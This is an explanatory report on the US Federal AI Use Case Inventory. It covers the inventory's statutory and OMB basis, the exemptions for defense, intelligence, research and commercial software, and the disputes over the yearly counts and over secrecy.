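# Exemptions and blind spots in the US Federal AI Use Case Inventory

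## What the inventory is and where its limits are written

The Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory is a yearly public list of how US government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). Each agency compiles its own list and posts it online. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies what to report, then combines the lists into a single file. Each entry describes one use case, a specific scenario in which an agency uses, buys or develops AI for its work. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* highlights the Department of Veterans Affairs' call-center voice bot and its software for summarizing clinical data.

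That figure does not cover all government use of AI, and was not meant to. Some departments are entirely exempt from reporting, some kinds of AI do not have to be listed, and agencies may withhold some entries from the public. A presidential order, a statute, an OMB memorandum and OMB's reporting instructions for each inventory year set slightly different limits.

### How the rules developed

President Trump created the inventory with Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. The order required agencies to list their non-classified and non-sensitive uses of AI, share the lists with one another and publish them. It also directed agencies to set up governance processes and experiment with AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*.

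A later president can revoke an executive order, so the duty became much more secure two years later, when Congress wrote it into section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act. President Biden signed the act on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense authorization law. *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, requires the director of OMB to have the head of each agency keep an inventory of current and planned AI uses, share it with other agencies and make it public. Agencies publish "in a manner determined by the Director", and only as far as is practicable and consistent with protecting privacy, sensitive law enforcement information and national security. The section encourages but does not require a single government-wide directory, and its last sentence exempts the Defense Department.

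Section 7225 doesn't mention research, everyday commercial software or the detail an entry needs, so OMB sets those limits itself and can change them without going back to Congress.

The early inventories were inconsistent, late and sometimes wrong, according to *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, an article from the trade news site FedScoop. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. OMB rebuilt much of the process in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) credits the memorandum with standardizing the definition of AI and collecting information on potential harms. In August, OMB issued detailed instructions to accompany it, *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence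 Reporting per EO 14110* (2024).

M-24-10 lasted about a year. On April 3, 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, rescinded it and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21. Agencies must still inventory their AI uses at least once a year, send the result to OMB and post a public version. The memorandum exempts the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, which comprises the agencies and parts of agencies listed in 50 U.S.C. § 3003, such as the CIA. It leaves the inventory's exact scope to the yearly instructions.

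OMB used to publish those instructions online, but it circulated the second Trump administration's first set, dated June 27, 2025, only inside the government. FedScoop obtained a copy, and its article *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* described a process much like the Biden administration's, but slimmer. The original deadline for reporting to OMB, November 4, fell during a government shutdown. The revised version, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to report to OMB and until January 28, 2026 to publish their inventories.

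### What an entry contains

A 2025 entry starts with the name of the use case, the agency and bureau, the topic and the stage of development. The agency then explains in free text what problem the AI should solve, what benefits it expects and what the system outputs. Further questions cover who built the system, what data went into training and testing it, whether it involves personal information that the agency holds, and whether the model uses demographic variables. An agency must answer more questions as a system gets closer to operation and as the risk rises.

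Agencies must answer nine more questions about high-impact AI in full operation, including whether the agency tested the system before deployment, whether anyone reviewed it independently, and whether a person can appeal the outcome. Since April 2025, "high-impact AI" has meant AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

OMB's 2025 instructions drop some of what it asked for in 2024. Agencies previously had to supply the identification number of any contract under which a company developed the system. The 2025 form has a field for the vendor's name instead, which is easier for a layperson to read but harder to trace to a particular contract. In 2024, agencies also had to keep entries for retired systems and mark them as no longer in use. Under the 2025 instructions, they report a retirement once and can delete the entry the following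 year.

In both years OMB let agencies remove the use case ID from the public version. Outside readers need the ID to follow a system from one year to the next when its name or description changes. Some agencies do not maintain the IDs at all, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Unlike removing the IDs from the public file, this is noncompliant.

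### The yearly counts

The combined list for 2023 held roughly 700 uses by FedScoop's count, though some tallies run as high as 757. OMB later posted that list with the 2024 one on the code-sharing site GitHub, in its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

The 2024 inventory has two totals. OMB's first count was 1,757, and late filings raised it to 2,133. The choice between them explains why news reports disagree about how fast the inventory grew:

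| Starting figure for 2024 | 2025 figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,757 (first count) | 3,611 | 105% |
| 2,133 (after late filings) | 3,611 | 69% |

GovExec used the first count, as did Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026). FedScoop calculated its "nearly 70%" from the later one. The lower rate is the better comparison because late filers also had time to get into the 2025 total. OMB published its 2025 file on April 14, 2026, eleven weeks after the agencies' deadline.

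Even the 69% increase probably overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting and that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Some of that growth could also reflect better reporting by other agencies.

Global Government Forum counts 1,818 of the inventory's 3,611 entries, about half, as deployed or piloted. About 9% are retired, and most of the rest are still in development or acquisition. The number of agencies that took part is uncertain. GovExec reports that 56 submitted, while FedScoop finds roughly 40 in the publication.

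### Who has to report

Congress borrowed its definition of "agency" from an older law, 44 U.S.C. § 3502(1). The definition covers executive departments, military departments, government corporations, other establishments in the executive branch (including the Executive Office of the President) and independent regulatory agencies. It therefore does not cover Congress or the federal courts.

Vought also lists exceptions to the definition in a footnote. They include the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the US territories, and the Government Accountability Office, which audited the inventories. Government-owned facilities run by contractors are also excluded, including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production. Los Alamos National Laboratory is one such facility.

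The exception for contractor-run facilities is probably narrower than it looks. Under it, a laboratory such as Los Alamos is not an agency with its own inventory. But the Energy Department, which owns Los Alamos, is an agency, and OMB requires agencies to list AI that third parties develop for them. A tool that the laboratory builds for the department's use therefore seems to belong in the department's inventory, unless another exclusion applies. This reasoning does not cover AI that the contractor uses for its own purposes.

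The 2020 order did not cover independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the president. The definition in the 2022 act includes them, and Vought confirmed in M-25-21 that they are covered. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) has lists for both 2024 and 2025.

### Four ways a use can be missing

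When a federal use of AI is not in the public inventory, the reason falls under one of four headings.

1. The statute does not reach it. Congress exempted the Defense Department in section 7225 and the Intelligence Community in section 7228. Bodies outside the definition of "agency" owe no inventory in the first place.
2. OMB's instructions exclude it. Civilian agencies need not list AI that forms part of a national security system, meaning an information system for intelligence, military or related purposes, and they can leave out much of their research. For common commercial AI, OMB has since 2025 accepted consolidated reporting, in which an agency confirms that it uses such tools for certain listed purposes and skips the full entry for each use.
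3. OMB has the entry and the public does not. An agency may withhold a use case where the law permits secrecy.
4. The agency does not list it. Officials may have concluded that the system is not AI or not a use case, or they may have overlooked it, or the agency may have filed late or not at all.

An agency that omits an AI use case because of the statute, one of OMB's exclusions or a valid legal ground for secrecy is following the rules. When an agency omits one without relying on any of these, it is harder to tell whether it made a defensible judgment or failed to comply.

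The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline. In September, its inspector general drew attention to an unlisted pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) links the pilot to a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed in January with Palantir, a data-analysis company. The inspector general believed the use was high-impact because the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent, but SBA managers disagreed.

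Even if the managers were right about that, the pilot would still need an entry, because OMB requires agencies to list pilots and systems they are still acquiring, high-impact or not. The SBA's best defense would be that it signed the contract after the December deadline for reporting to OMB, and that OMB encourages updates between inventories but doesn't generally require them. FedScoop doesn't report the SBA making this argument, and the agency accepted the inspector general's recommendation to set up a process for collecting all its AI uses.

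Someone who searches the inventory and finds nothing cannot tell which of the four explanations applies. For 2024, OMB partly addressed this by requiring aggregate metrics, which gave totals in place of individual entries for the Defense Department's uses and for withheld ones. The 2025 instructions do not require these totals.

### The main exclusions compared

| | 2020 order | 2024 instructions | 2025 instructions |
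|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Excluded | No individual entries; aggregate metrics required | Excluded |
| Intelligence Community | Excluded where an agency or component works wholly within it | Excluded | Excluded |
| National security systems | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Research | Research and development excluded | Research and development excluded, unless it significantly influences decisions about individuals or has an approved agreement to move into operations | Basic and applied research excluded, with the same two exceptions and a third for research meant to produce an application for agency use |
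| Common commercial AI | Excluded when embedded in products such as word processors | No general exclusion | Consolidated reporting for 20 listed purposes, unless the use is high-impact |
| Uses the law allows agencies to keep secret | Classified and sensitive uses excluded | Reported to OMB where possible; withheld from the public; aggregate metrics required | Reported to OMB; withheld from the public |
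| Independent regulators | Excluded | Covered | Covered |

No instructions for the 2026 inventory appear to be public as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exist, because OMB shared the previous year's instructions only within the government.

### When the statutory duty ends

The duty in section 7225 lasts five years. It began no later than 60 days after December 23, 2022, so it ends about February 21, 2028. If agencies keep to a January publication date, the inventory for 2027 will be the last one the statute requires, unless Congress renews the duty.

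The inventory would not automatically stop, because Executive Order 13960 and M-25-21 have no matching end date and would still require a yearly list. But a president can revoke the order, and an OMB director can replace the memorandum, as Vought did with M-24-10. The requirement would be least secure for independent regulators, since the order never covered them and their duty to publish would then depend on the memorandum alone.

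## National security systems, intelligence agencies and the Defense Department

Three rules keep most military and intelligence AI out of the inventory. The first excludes AI that is part of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. The second excludes any AI used by the Intelligence Community, regardless of purpose. The third, in the statute, exempts the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

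### National security systems

OMB takes its definition from 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6), part of the federal law on information security. The definition covers systems that an agency uses or operates, and systems that a contractor or other organization runs for it. Such a system is a national security system if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It involves intelligence activities.
- It involves codes and code-breaking related to national security.
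- It involves the command and control of military forces.
- It involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon.
- It is critical to carrying out a military or intelligence mission directly, and is not a routine administrative system such as payroll.
- It is subject at all times to the procedures for protecting classified information.

AI is outside the inventory only while an agency uses it as a component of a national security system. M-25-21 also applies to the AI function itself rather than to the whole information system around it. The exclusion therefore depends on how an agency uses a product. For example, if a civilian department runs one copy of a translation tool on a classified network and another in an office that handles benefit claims, it can leave out the first use but must list the second.

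Like the limits on research and commercial software, this exclusion is not in section 7225, so OMB could narrow it without a new law.

### The Intelligence Community

Some members of the Intelligence Community are whole agencies, such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Others are parts of civilian departments, including the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research and the intelligence offices of the Treasury and Homeland Security. The statutory list also includes the "intelligence elements" of the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Energy Department and the Coast Guard, and the president can add to it.

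In section 7228, Congress exempted the Intelligence Community from the inventory requirement in section 7225, whatever the AI is used for. If the CIA had a chatbot that answered employees' questions about parental leave, the CIA would not have to list it, and OMB could not use section 7225 to demand an entry.

### Agencies that are partly inside

At Homeland Security, it is fairly clear which offices are exempt, because the statute names the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis but not Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE's AI can fall outside the inventory only if it is part of a national security system or meets one of OMB's other exclusions.

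The FBI is harder to divide. It investigates ordinary crime as well as terrorism and espionage, and the statute does not specify which of its parts count as intelligence elements. The table shows how the rules would apply if the FBI used one translation tool in four places:

| Where the FBI uses the tool | Must it list the use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud squad, on an unclassified network | Yes | Neither exclusion applies |
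| An intelligence element, on a classified network | No | Both exclusions apply |
| An intelligence element, for personnel paperwork on an unclassified network | No | Intelligence Community |
| A squad outside the intelligence elements, on a classified network | No | National security system |

An entry for the tool would describe only the fraud squad's use. Readers could not tell from it whether the other three existed.

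Auditors have provided some information about AI uses excluded from the inventory. The Justice Department's inspector general audited how the FBI and the DEA were adopting AI in their intelligence work, as Congress had ordered in the 2023 defense act. According to Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns*, the DEA had one AI tool, which came from outside the agency. The FBI had begun to document its use cases, but its AI Ethics Council had a backlog, and pending reviews averaged 170 days in 2024.

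FBI staff also told the inspector general that vendors build AI into their products without disclosing it. The FBI could be certain whether a product contained AI only if the vendor supplied a list of the software's components, and few vendors did. An internal list of every AI use the FBI knew about could therefore still be incomplete.

### The Defense Department's missing totals

The U.S. Code exempts the department in one sentence: "Nothing in this section shall apply to the Department of Defense." This removes the department from section 7225 but doesn't stop OMB from asking for information under another authority, as it did in 2024.

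M-24-10 and the 2024 instructions required the department to collect information on its use cases internally and report aggregate metrics to OMB and the public every year. Other agencies had to report the same metrics for the use cases they withheld. OMB told agencies to submit the metrics through an online form, but its instructions did not set a date for the public release or specify what the metrics should count.

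The totals would also have been incomplete, because M-24-10 did not cover AI in national security systems. The Defense Department's figure would probably have left out weapons and command systems. Civilian agencies had to report totals for AI that they disclosed to OMB but withheld from the public, but not for AI that they excluded as part of a national security system.

When OMB published the first combined list for 2024, it was unclear when the aggregate metrics would follow, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. In the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*, from that winter, the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer cited the statutory exemption and wrote that the department was maintaining an internal inventory "in line with requirements for other federal agencies". The inventory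 so far consisted of "an initial list", and the office did not give a number of use cases. The office reported that it had issued no waivers from the safeguards for risky AI and planned to finish checking its approach by January 10.

No totals appear to have been published since, either for the Defense Department or for other agencies' withheld uses. The department may have sent OMB figures that neither released. If it did not, it probably fell short of the 2024 rule, because being exempt from the inventory did not exempt it from the separate requirement to report totals. The instructions gave no publication date, however, so it is hard to say when the department would have been late.

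Descriptions of the Defense Department as subject to "aggregate-only reporting" are accurate for the 2024 rule but now out of date. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the 2024 instructions on January 20, 2025, and OMB Director Russell Vought left aggregate metrics out of memorandum M-25-21 that April. The memorandum and OMB's 2025 instructions do not require the department to report in any less detailed form. A note to the memorandum's table of deadlines might suggest otherwise, because it still describes the department as exempt from inventorying "individual use cases".

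### What still binds the department

The rest of M-25-21 still applies to the Defense Department, except where the department uses AI as a component of a national security system. Before deploying high-impact AI, the department must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human. Vought gave agencies a year, until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices. They must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

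These safeguards cover a good deal of the department's work. Vought presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for diagnosing patients, hiring or promoting federal employees, or controlling access to government buildings, all of which the department does. But the Intelligence Community is exempt, though Vought encourages it to adopt the safeguards, so they do not bind the NSA or the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are both part of the department.

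The department must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state that it has no waivers. OMB set a deadline of April 3, 2026 for the summaries. If an agency has to keep a use case secret, it must still publish how many such uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. These counts, which cover only exceptions to the safeguards, are the only part of the 2024 approach to totals that the 2025 instructions keep.

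If a veterans' hospital uses AI to help read scans, the Department of Veterans Affairs has to list it in the inventory. A military hospital that uses the same software has to test it to the same standard, but the public will see a record only if the Defense Department waives a requirement. This example is realistic because, in its 2024 statement, the Defense Department described joining an interagency effort to bring approved medical devices into line with M-24-10.

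### What is known from other sources

The Defense Department does disclose some of its AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) included it among 12 agencies that had publicly reported uses of generative AI, and GAO interviewed its officials about the obstacles they faced. But GAO's count of AI use cases, which rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, covers only the other 11 agencies because the department has no public inventory.

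GAO had already examined the department's internal AI list in an audit published in March 2022, *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance*. The department was therefore trying to catalogue its AI more than two years before OMB asked it for totals.

Details of particular systems tend to emerge through contracts and disputes. Amos Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes the Maven Smart System, which Palantir owns and licenses to the Army for analyzing satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data. Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also discusses a battlefield communications system that Palantir, the weapons maker Anduril and other companies are building. In a memo, the Army's chief technology officer called it a "black box" and found that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army says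 it has since mitigated the problems.

Such accounts can contain more than an inventory entry would, since agencies rarely describe their own systems as black boxes. But readers can't use them to judge how many other systems exist or how typical the described systems are.

### The internal inventory of 2024 and its repeal

The Biden administration created separate rules for AI in national security systems. In October 2024, President Biden issued a memorandum known as NSM-25, and the White House released the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) with it. Every federal use of AI was meant to fall under either M-24-10 or the framework.

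The framework required a yearly inventory, but only of high-impact uses. Agencies had to describe each use, including its purpose, benefits and risks, and how they were managing those risks. The inventory went to the president's national security adviser, and the framework did not require a public version.

The secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence each had to publish a yearly count of waivers and the number still active. Agencies also had to publish any categories they added to the framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, although part of a list could be classified. An official responsible for privacy and civil liberties, or other oversight, had to report on AI oversight at least once a year and release as much of the report as secrecy rules allowed.

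These rules are no longer in force. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

The White House gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a replacement policy on AI in these systems, including reporting requirements. No such policy appears to be public as of early December, although the government could have issued one without publishing it. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex.

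The new policy might not bring back an inventory. It should match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, but officials could follow that memorandum closely without asking the Defense Department or the Intelligence Community for a list of their AI uses.

### What Congress added for fiscal 2026

Congress set its own requirements in the annual defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the main provision on intelligence agencies in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). Each part of the Intelligence Community must have a chief AI officer, and its head must track how well its AI performs, including whether it is safe, fair and lawful. Within a year, the Intelligence Community's chief information officer must identify the commonly used systems that other intelligence agencies could most easily reuse.

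An agency can hardly track the performance of its AI without knowing what AI it has, so in practice the law probably requires an internal list. The search for reusable systems should produce a second, partial list. Section 6602 does not require anyone to publish either list.

Two other provisions of the act are narrower. According to Toh, section 6603 requires testing standards for widely available models such as ChatGPT when intelligence agencies use them. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees when it waives its internal rules on autonomous weapons, describing each weapon and giving the reason for the waiver. Toh welcomes the act as a sign that Congress will no longer leave the matter to the president, but calls its rules for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with those of 2024, which were no longer in force six months after he wrote.

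### The dispute over secrecy

Critics argue that "national security" covers a great deal of surveillance of people inside the United States. Toh writes that intelligence agencies increasingly use AI to investigate drug trafficking and to search social media for threats of violence. The same tools can combine scattered personal data into a picture of someone's relationships, movements and political views. They can also misread context, especially in languages other than English, and mark the wrong person as a threat.

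The legal definition allows for domestic uses, because a system that involves intelligence activities counts as a national security system wherever the people it monitors live. The Biden administration's framework is good evidence that officials thought such uses likely enough to need rules, though it doesn't show how many there are. There, the White House presumed AI to be high-impact if it tracked people in real time by biometrics alone for military or law enforcement action, or labeled someone a suspected terrorist to inform decisions about their liberty or immigration status. The White House also extended M-24-10's list of sensitive uses, many of them in policing, to national security systems when the activity took place in the United States or affected US persons.

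Before OMB wrote its 2024 rules, Homeland Security added facial comparison and machine learning tools to its inventory. In *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, Ben Winters, then a lawyer at the group, hoped that OMB would not "broadly exempt" such tools as national security. OMB's exclusion turned out to be narrower than that. It exempts a Homeland Security tool that serves national security only if the tool is part of a national security system or belongs to the Intelligence Community. But each agency applies this test itself, and OMB's instructions do not require it to report what it excluded, so an agency that excluded too much would be hard to catch.

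The government says other rules already cover these systems. Vought writes in a footnote to M-25-21 that national security systems "are governed through other policy", and points to the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethical principles and the directive on autonomous weapons. The White House's NSPM-11 bars unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. Its *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires these systems to meet cybersecurity standards at least equal to those for other federal systems.

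EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) disputes that the new rules, NSPM-11, serve the same function as the 2024 framework. The earlier framework banned certain uses and required agencies to take specific steps before deploying a risky system. NSPM-11 contains general commitments but no comparable procedure. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also extend to noncitizens in the United States.

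Even strong internal rules would not tell the public what AI agencies use. The government argues that disclosing this would expose its methods, and Congress has accepted that argument more than once. Section 7225 protects national security information from publication, and section 6602 limits AI sharing even among intelligence agencies to what the protection of sources and methods allows. The concern is reasonable because an inventory entry can include a system's vendor, training data and outputs, which a foreign intelligence service could use to work out what the system is likely to miss.

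The argument that disclosure helps adversaries evade AI systems is much weaker against publishing totals. Knowing that the Pentagon has several hundred systems would be unlikely to help an adversary evade any one of them, and in 2024 the government was willing to require public counts from both the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A total would also be of little use to critics, because it would not show whether any of the systems monitored people in the United States. The framework's high-impact inventory would have recorded such uses, but only officials would have seen the records.

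## Research and everyday commercial software

The limits on research and commercial software have changed with nearly every new set of rules, adding or removing so many entries that one year's inventory is hard to compare with the next. The military and intelligence exclusions have changed little since 2020, apart from the short-lived requirement to publish totals.

### How the research exclusion narrowed

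President Trump's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) excluded all AI research and development. Agencies were supposed to keep the order's principles in mind when their research aimed at future government uses, but they did not have to list that research in the inventory.

OMB's treatment of research was less consistent in 2024. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the March memorandum known as M-24-10, excluded basic and applied research but covered research meant to develop a particular AI application within the agency. The reporting instructions that followed in August excluded research and development in general, using a definition from the government's budget rules that includes work "to devise new applications using available knowledge". An agency building an AI tool for its own staff could therefore treat the work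 as research and leave it out, even though the memorandum covered it. The instructions also required agencies to list planned uses once they had committed money to them, so it was unclear where research stopped and a planned use began.

For 2025, OMB excluded only basic and applied research. It kept the two exceptions from 2024, so agencies must list research AI that significantly influences decisions about individuals or has an approved agreement to move into operations. They must now also list research meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency's use. This largely restored the rule in M-24-10, which Vought had kept almost word for word in M-25-21.

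Vought defines basic research as work to understand phenomena without a specific application in mind, and applied research as original investigation into how to meet a specific practical aim. If a NASA scientist trains a model on old telescope images to learn how galaxies form, that is basic research, and NASA can leave it out of the inventory. If NASA develops a model to schedule its telescopes, it must list the project even before the model works. A model that looks for cracks in rocket parts is applied research if NASA wants to learn whether the method works, but it needs an entry if NASA is developing it for its own inspections. An outsider would struggle to check which purpose was the real one.

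The exception for decisions is also limited to individuals. A research model that influenced where an agency allowed drilling would not trigger it.

M-25-21 has a related exclusion for AI that an agency is examining rather than using. The memorandum does not cover a company's AI tool when a regulator tests whether the tool breaks the law, but it does when the regulator uses the tool to investigate someone else. The 2025 reporting instructions don't repeat this exclusion, but they implement the memorandum, so agencies can probably rely on the exclusion.

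### NASA, the Energy Department and the growth figures

NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries to 425 because the agency began including research and development uses that it had not listed before. Dooren, its spokeswoman, told FedScoop that NASA was responding to new reporting requirements and to "feedback from the 2024 submissions".

Most of the earlier omissions were probably lawful, because the 2024 instructions broadly excluded research and development. But the mention of feedback leaves open the possibility that NASA's 2024 list was incomplete even under those rules.

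The Energy Department's count rose in 2023, which the department attributed to clarification of what counted as research and development. It fell in 2024, then rose 330% to 340 in 2025, which implies about 79 entries in 2024. The table shows how much the two agencies contributed to the government's total, using that estimate for the Energy Department's 2024 figure.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | Share of total increase |
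|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 18 | 425 | 407 | 28% |
| Energy Department | About 79 | 340 | About 261 | About 18% |
| All other agencies | About 2,036 | 2,846 | About 810 | About 55% |
| Total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 1,478 | 100% |

Without these two agencies, the inventory grew by about 40% instead of 69%. Changes in reporting probably explain much of the Energy Department's fall in 2024 and rise in 2025, because a department is unlikely to have cut its use of AI in one year and then quadrupled it in the next. Some of the rise may reflect new projects, and FedScoop does not give the department's reasons for either change.

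The 2025 total alone can't show "a sharp acceleration in adoption", as ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* described it. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis of the inventories, concluded that clearer OMB guidance in 2024 and 2025 probably explains some of the growth and that real expansion explains some too. She told FedScoop that NASA probably contributed as well.

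NASA's new entries also changed what the government appeared to use AI for, making science the most common topic in the 2025 inventory, although many entries had no topic. Researchers' everyday tools distort the inventory less. According to Brookings, some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI use cases, occasionally more than once, while others did not list them.

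Counting only systems in pilot or full operation would give a better measure of adoption. Dooren said most of NASA's AI was still in research or discovery, so this count would exclude much of the agency's increase. The 2025 form also asks when each pilot or operational use began. If agencies answer reliably, analysts could count the uses that started in a given year, even if agencies first reported them later.

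### Commercial products before 2025

The 2020 order excluded AI embedded in common commercial products, "such as word processors or map navigation systems". Agencies still had to follow the law when they used these products.

Congress used nearly the same words in the Advancing American AI Act, but put them in the definition of an "artificial intelligence system". That definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, excludes common commercial products. The inventory requirement in section 7225 uses another term, "artificial intelligence use cases", which the act does not define. An agency could argue that Congress meant to keep word processors out of the inventory as well. OMB reads the act as not excluding them, and the wording supports OMB's reading.

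The 2024 instructions did not exclude commercial products. Agencies had to list AI whether it stood alone or was part of another application, and OMB asked whether each use relied solely on off-the-shelf or freely available products. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore listed a feature that unlocks phones by face. The entry, *Facial Recognition Unlock*, describes the system's output in one sentence, which says that the feature unlocks the phone, and gives "N/A" for all four dates.

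The entry also matches the use to a "list of general commercial AI products and services", so agencies were already separating out routine software in 2024. Its wording for face unlocking reappears in OMB's 2025 instructions, but HHS had given the feature its own entry, HHS-COTS-00015 (COTS stands for "commercial off-the-shelf"). Moving such entries to a separate list would have lowered the 2025 total, while the new research rule raised it. There appears to be no published figure for how many entries moved.

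### The 20 purposes

Under consolidated reporting, an agency can report a common commercial use once, even if many offices share it. OMB allows this for 20 purposes:

| Type of work | Purposes |
|---|---|
| Meetings and time | Scheduling meetings within government; tracking time spent on tasks; transcribing or summarizing virtual meetings and interviews |
| Email and publicity | Sorting incoming email; editing images, videos and other public affairs material; managing social media posts |
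| Writing and analysis | Writing first drafts; improving written text; summarizing long reports; making charts; using AI tools in word processors |
| Computing | Generating code; searching agency information; managing cybersecurity; handling internal help desk tickets; unlocking devices by face |
| Supplies, news and travel | Cataloging items in a storage room; selecting news articles; planning routes; booking accommodation |

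OMB writes that these uses "cannot be omitted entirely" because agencies have to meet their statutory obligations. Each agency must confirm them to OMB and post the list on its website. A high-impact use still needs a full entry, even if the table lists its purpose.

The arrangement covers more than the products that Congress and the 2020 order had in mind. OMB's rules for buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also from April 2025, exempt common commercial products. One part of the test is whether a product is widely available to the public rather than specialized or customized for an agency. The other is whether it has "substantial non-AI purposes or functionalities", according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). A word processor passes both parts, but ChatGPT probably fails the second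 because it does little without the AI. Yet an agency can put ChatGPT on its consolidated list when staff use it to write first drafts, because OMB sorts these uses by purpose.

Some agencies also combine entries in their main inventories. According to DOJ's *AI Inventory*, the department merges entries when several of its components use the same commercial tool solely for the same purpose. It also merges entries for its litigation software, although the AI features and purposes vary. Brookings found other agencies listing one tool several times for different offices. An entry in one department can therefore represent far more use than an entry in another.

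### What the Trade Commission's table reveals

The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigates how imports affect American industries, has no individual entries for 2025. In USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the agency reports that it found no AI uses beyond those involving commercial products. Its whole inventory is a table of 11 purposes. These four rows are typical:

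| Purpose | Product | Estimated licenses or users |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing or summarizing virtual meetings and interviews | M365 Copilot, Teams | 1–100 |
| Summarizing long reports | M365 Copilot | 1–100 |
| Selecting news articles | Meltwater | 1–100 |
| Booking accommodation | SAP Concur | 1–100 |

Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, appears in nine of the 11 rows. The table shows which companies supply the commission and what staff do with the products. Every row gives the same range of 1 to 100 users, which rules out very wide use, but the nine Copilot rows could describe the same few employees or several hundred different ones.

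The table also doesn't show what kind of documents Copilot summarizes, so a company's evidence in a trade dispute would belong in the same row as a report on office furniture. A full entry would describe the problem the tool was meant to solve and whether it involved personal information that the agency holds.

A table can be more useful when it includes the purposes an agency does not use AI for. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which decides disputes over workplace safety citations, answers yes or no for each of 20 purposes in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). It reports five uses, including Microsoft's and CrowdStrike's security software. It says it does not use AI to write first drafts or summarize long reports, and these two answers matter more than the others because the agency decides cases.

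GovExec counts 56 participating agencies, while Brookings finds 41 with individual use cases. Agencies like the Trade Commission may also explain part of the gap, because an agency that sent OMB only a commercial list could be in GovExec's count but not in Brookings's.

### When an office tool does consequential work

A general chatbot bought for office tasks can also help decide someone's case. Suppose an immigration officer interviews an asylum applicant by video, and a commercial tool summarizes the conversation. The officer then has a chatbot summarize a report on the applicant's country and draft the decision. All three tasks are among OMB's 20 purposes.

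As a safeguard, agencies must list high-impact AI separately. The agency would have to list this use in full if the officer relied mainly on the summaries. If the officer also read the transcript and the report, the agency could conclude that the AI was not a principal basis for the decision and keep the use on the consolidated list. Even then, a mistake in the summary, such as a wrong date, might make the applicant seem less credible. Vought acknowledges in a footnote to M-25-21 that AI can be part of a decision in a sensitive area without meeting the definition of high-impact.

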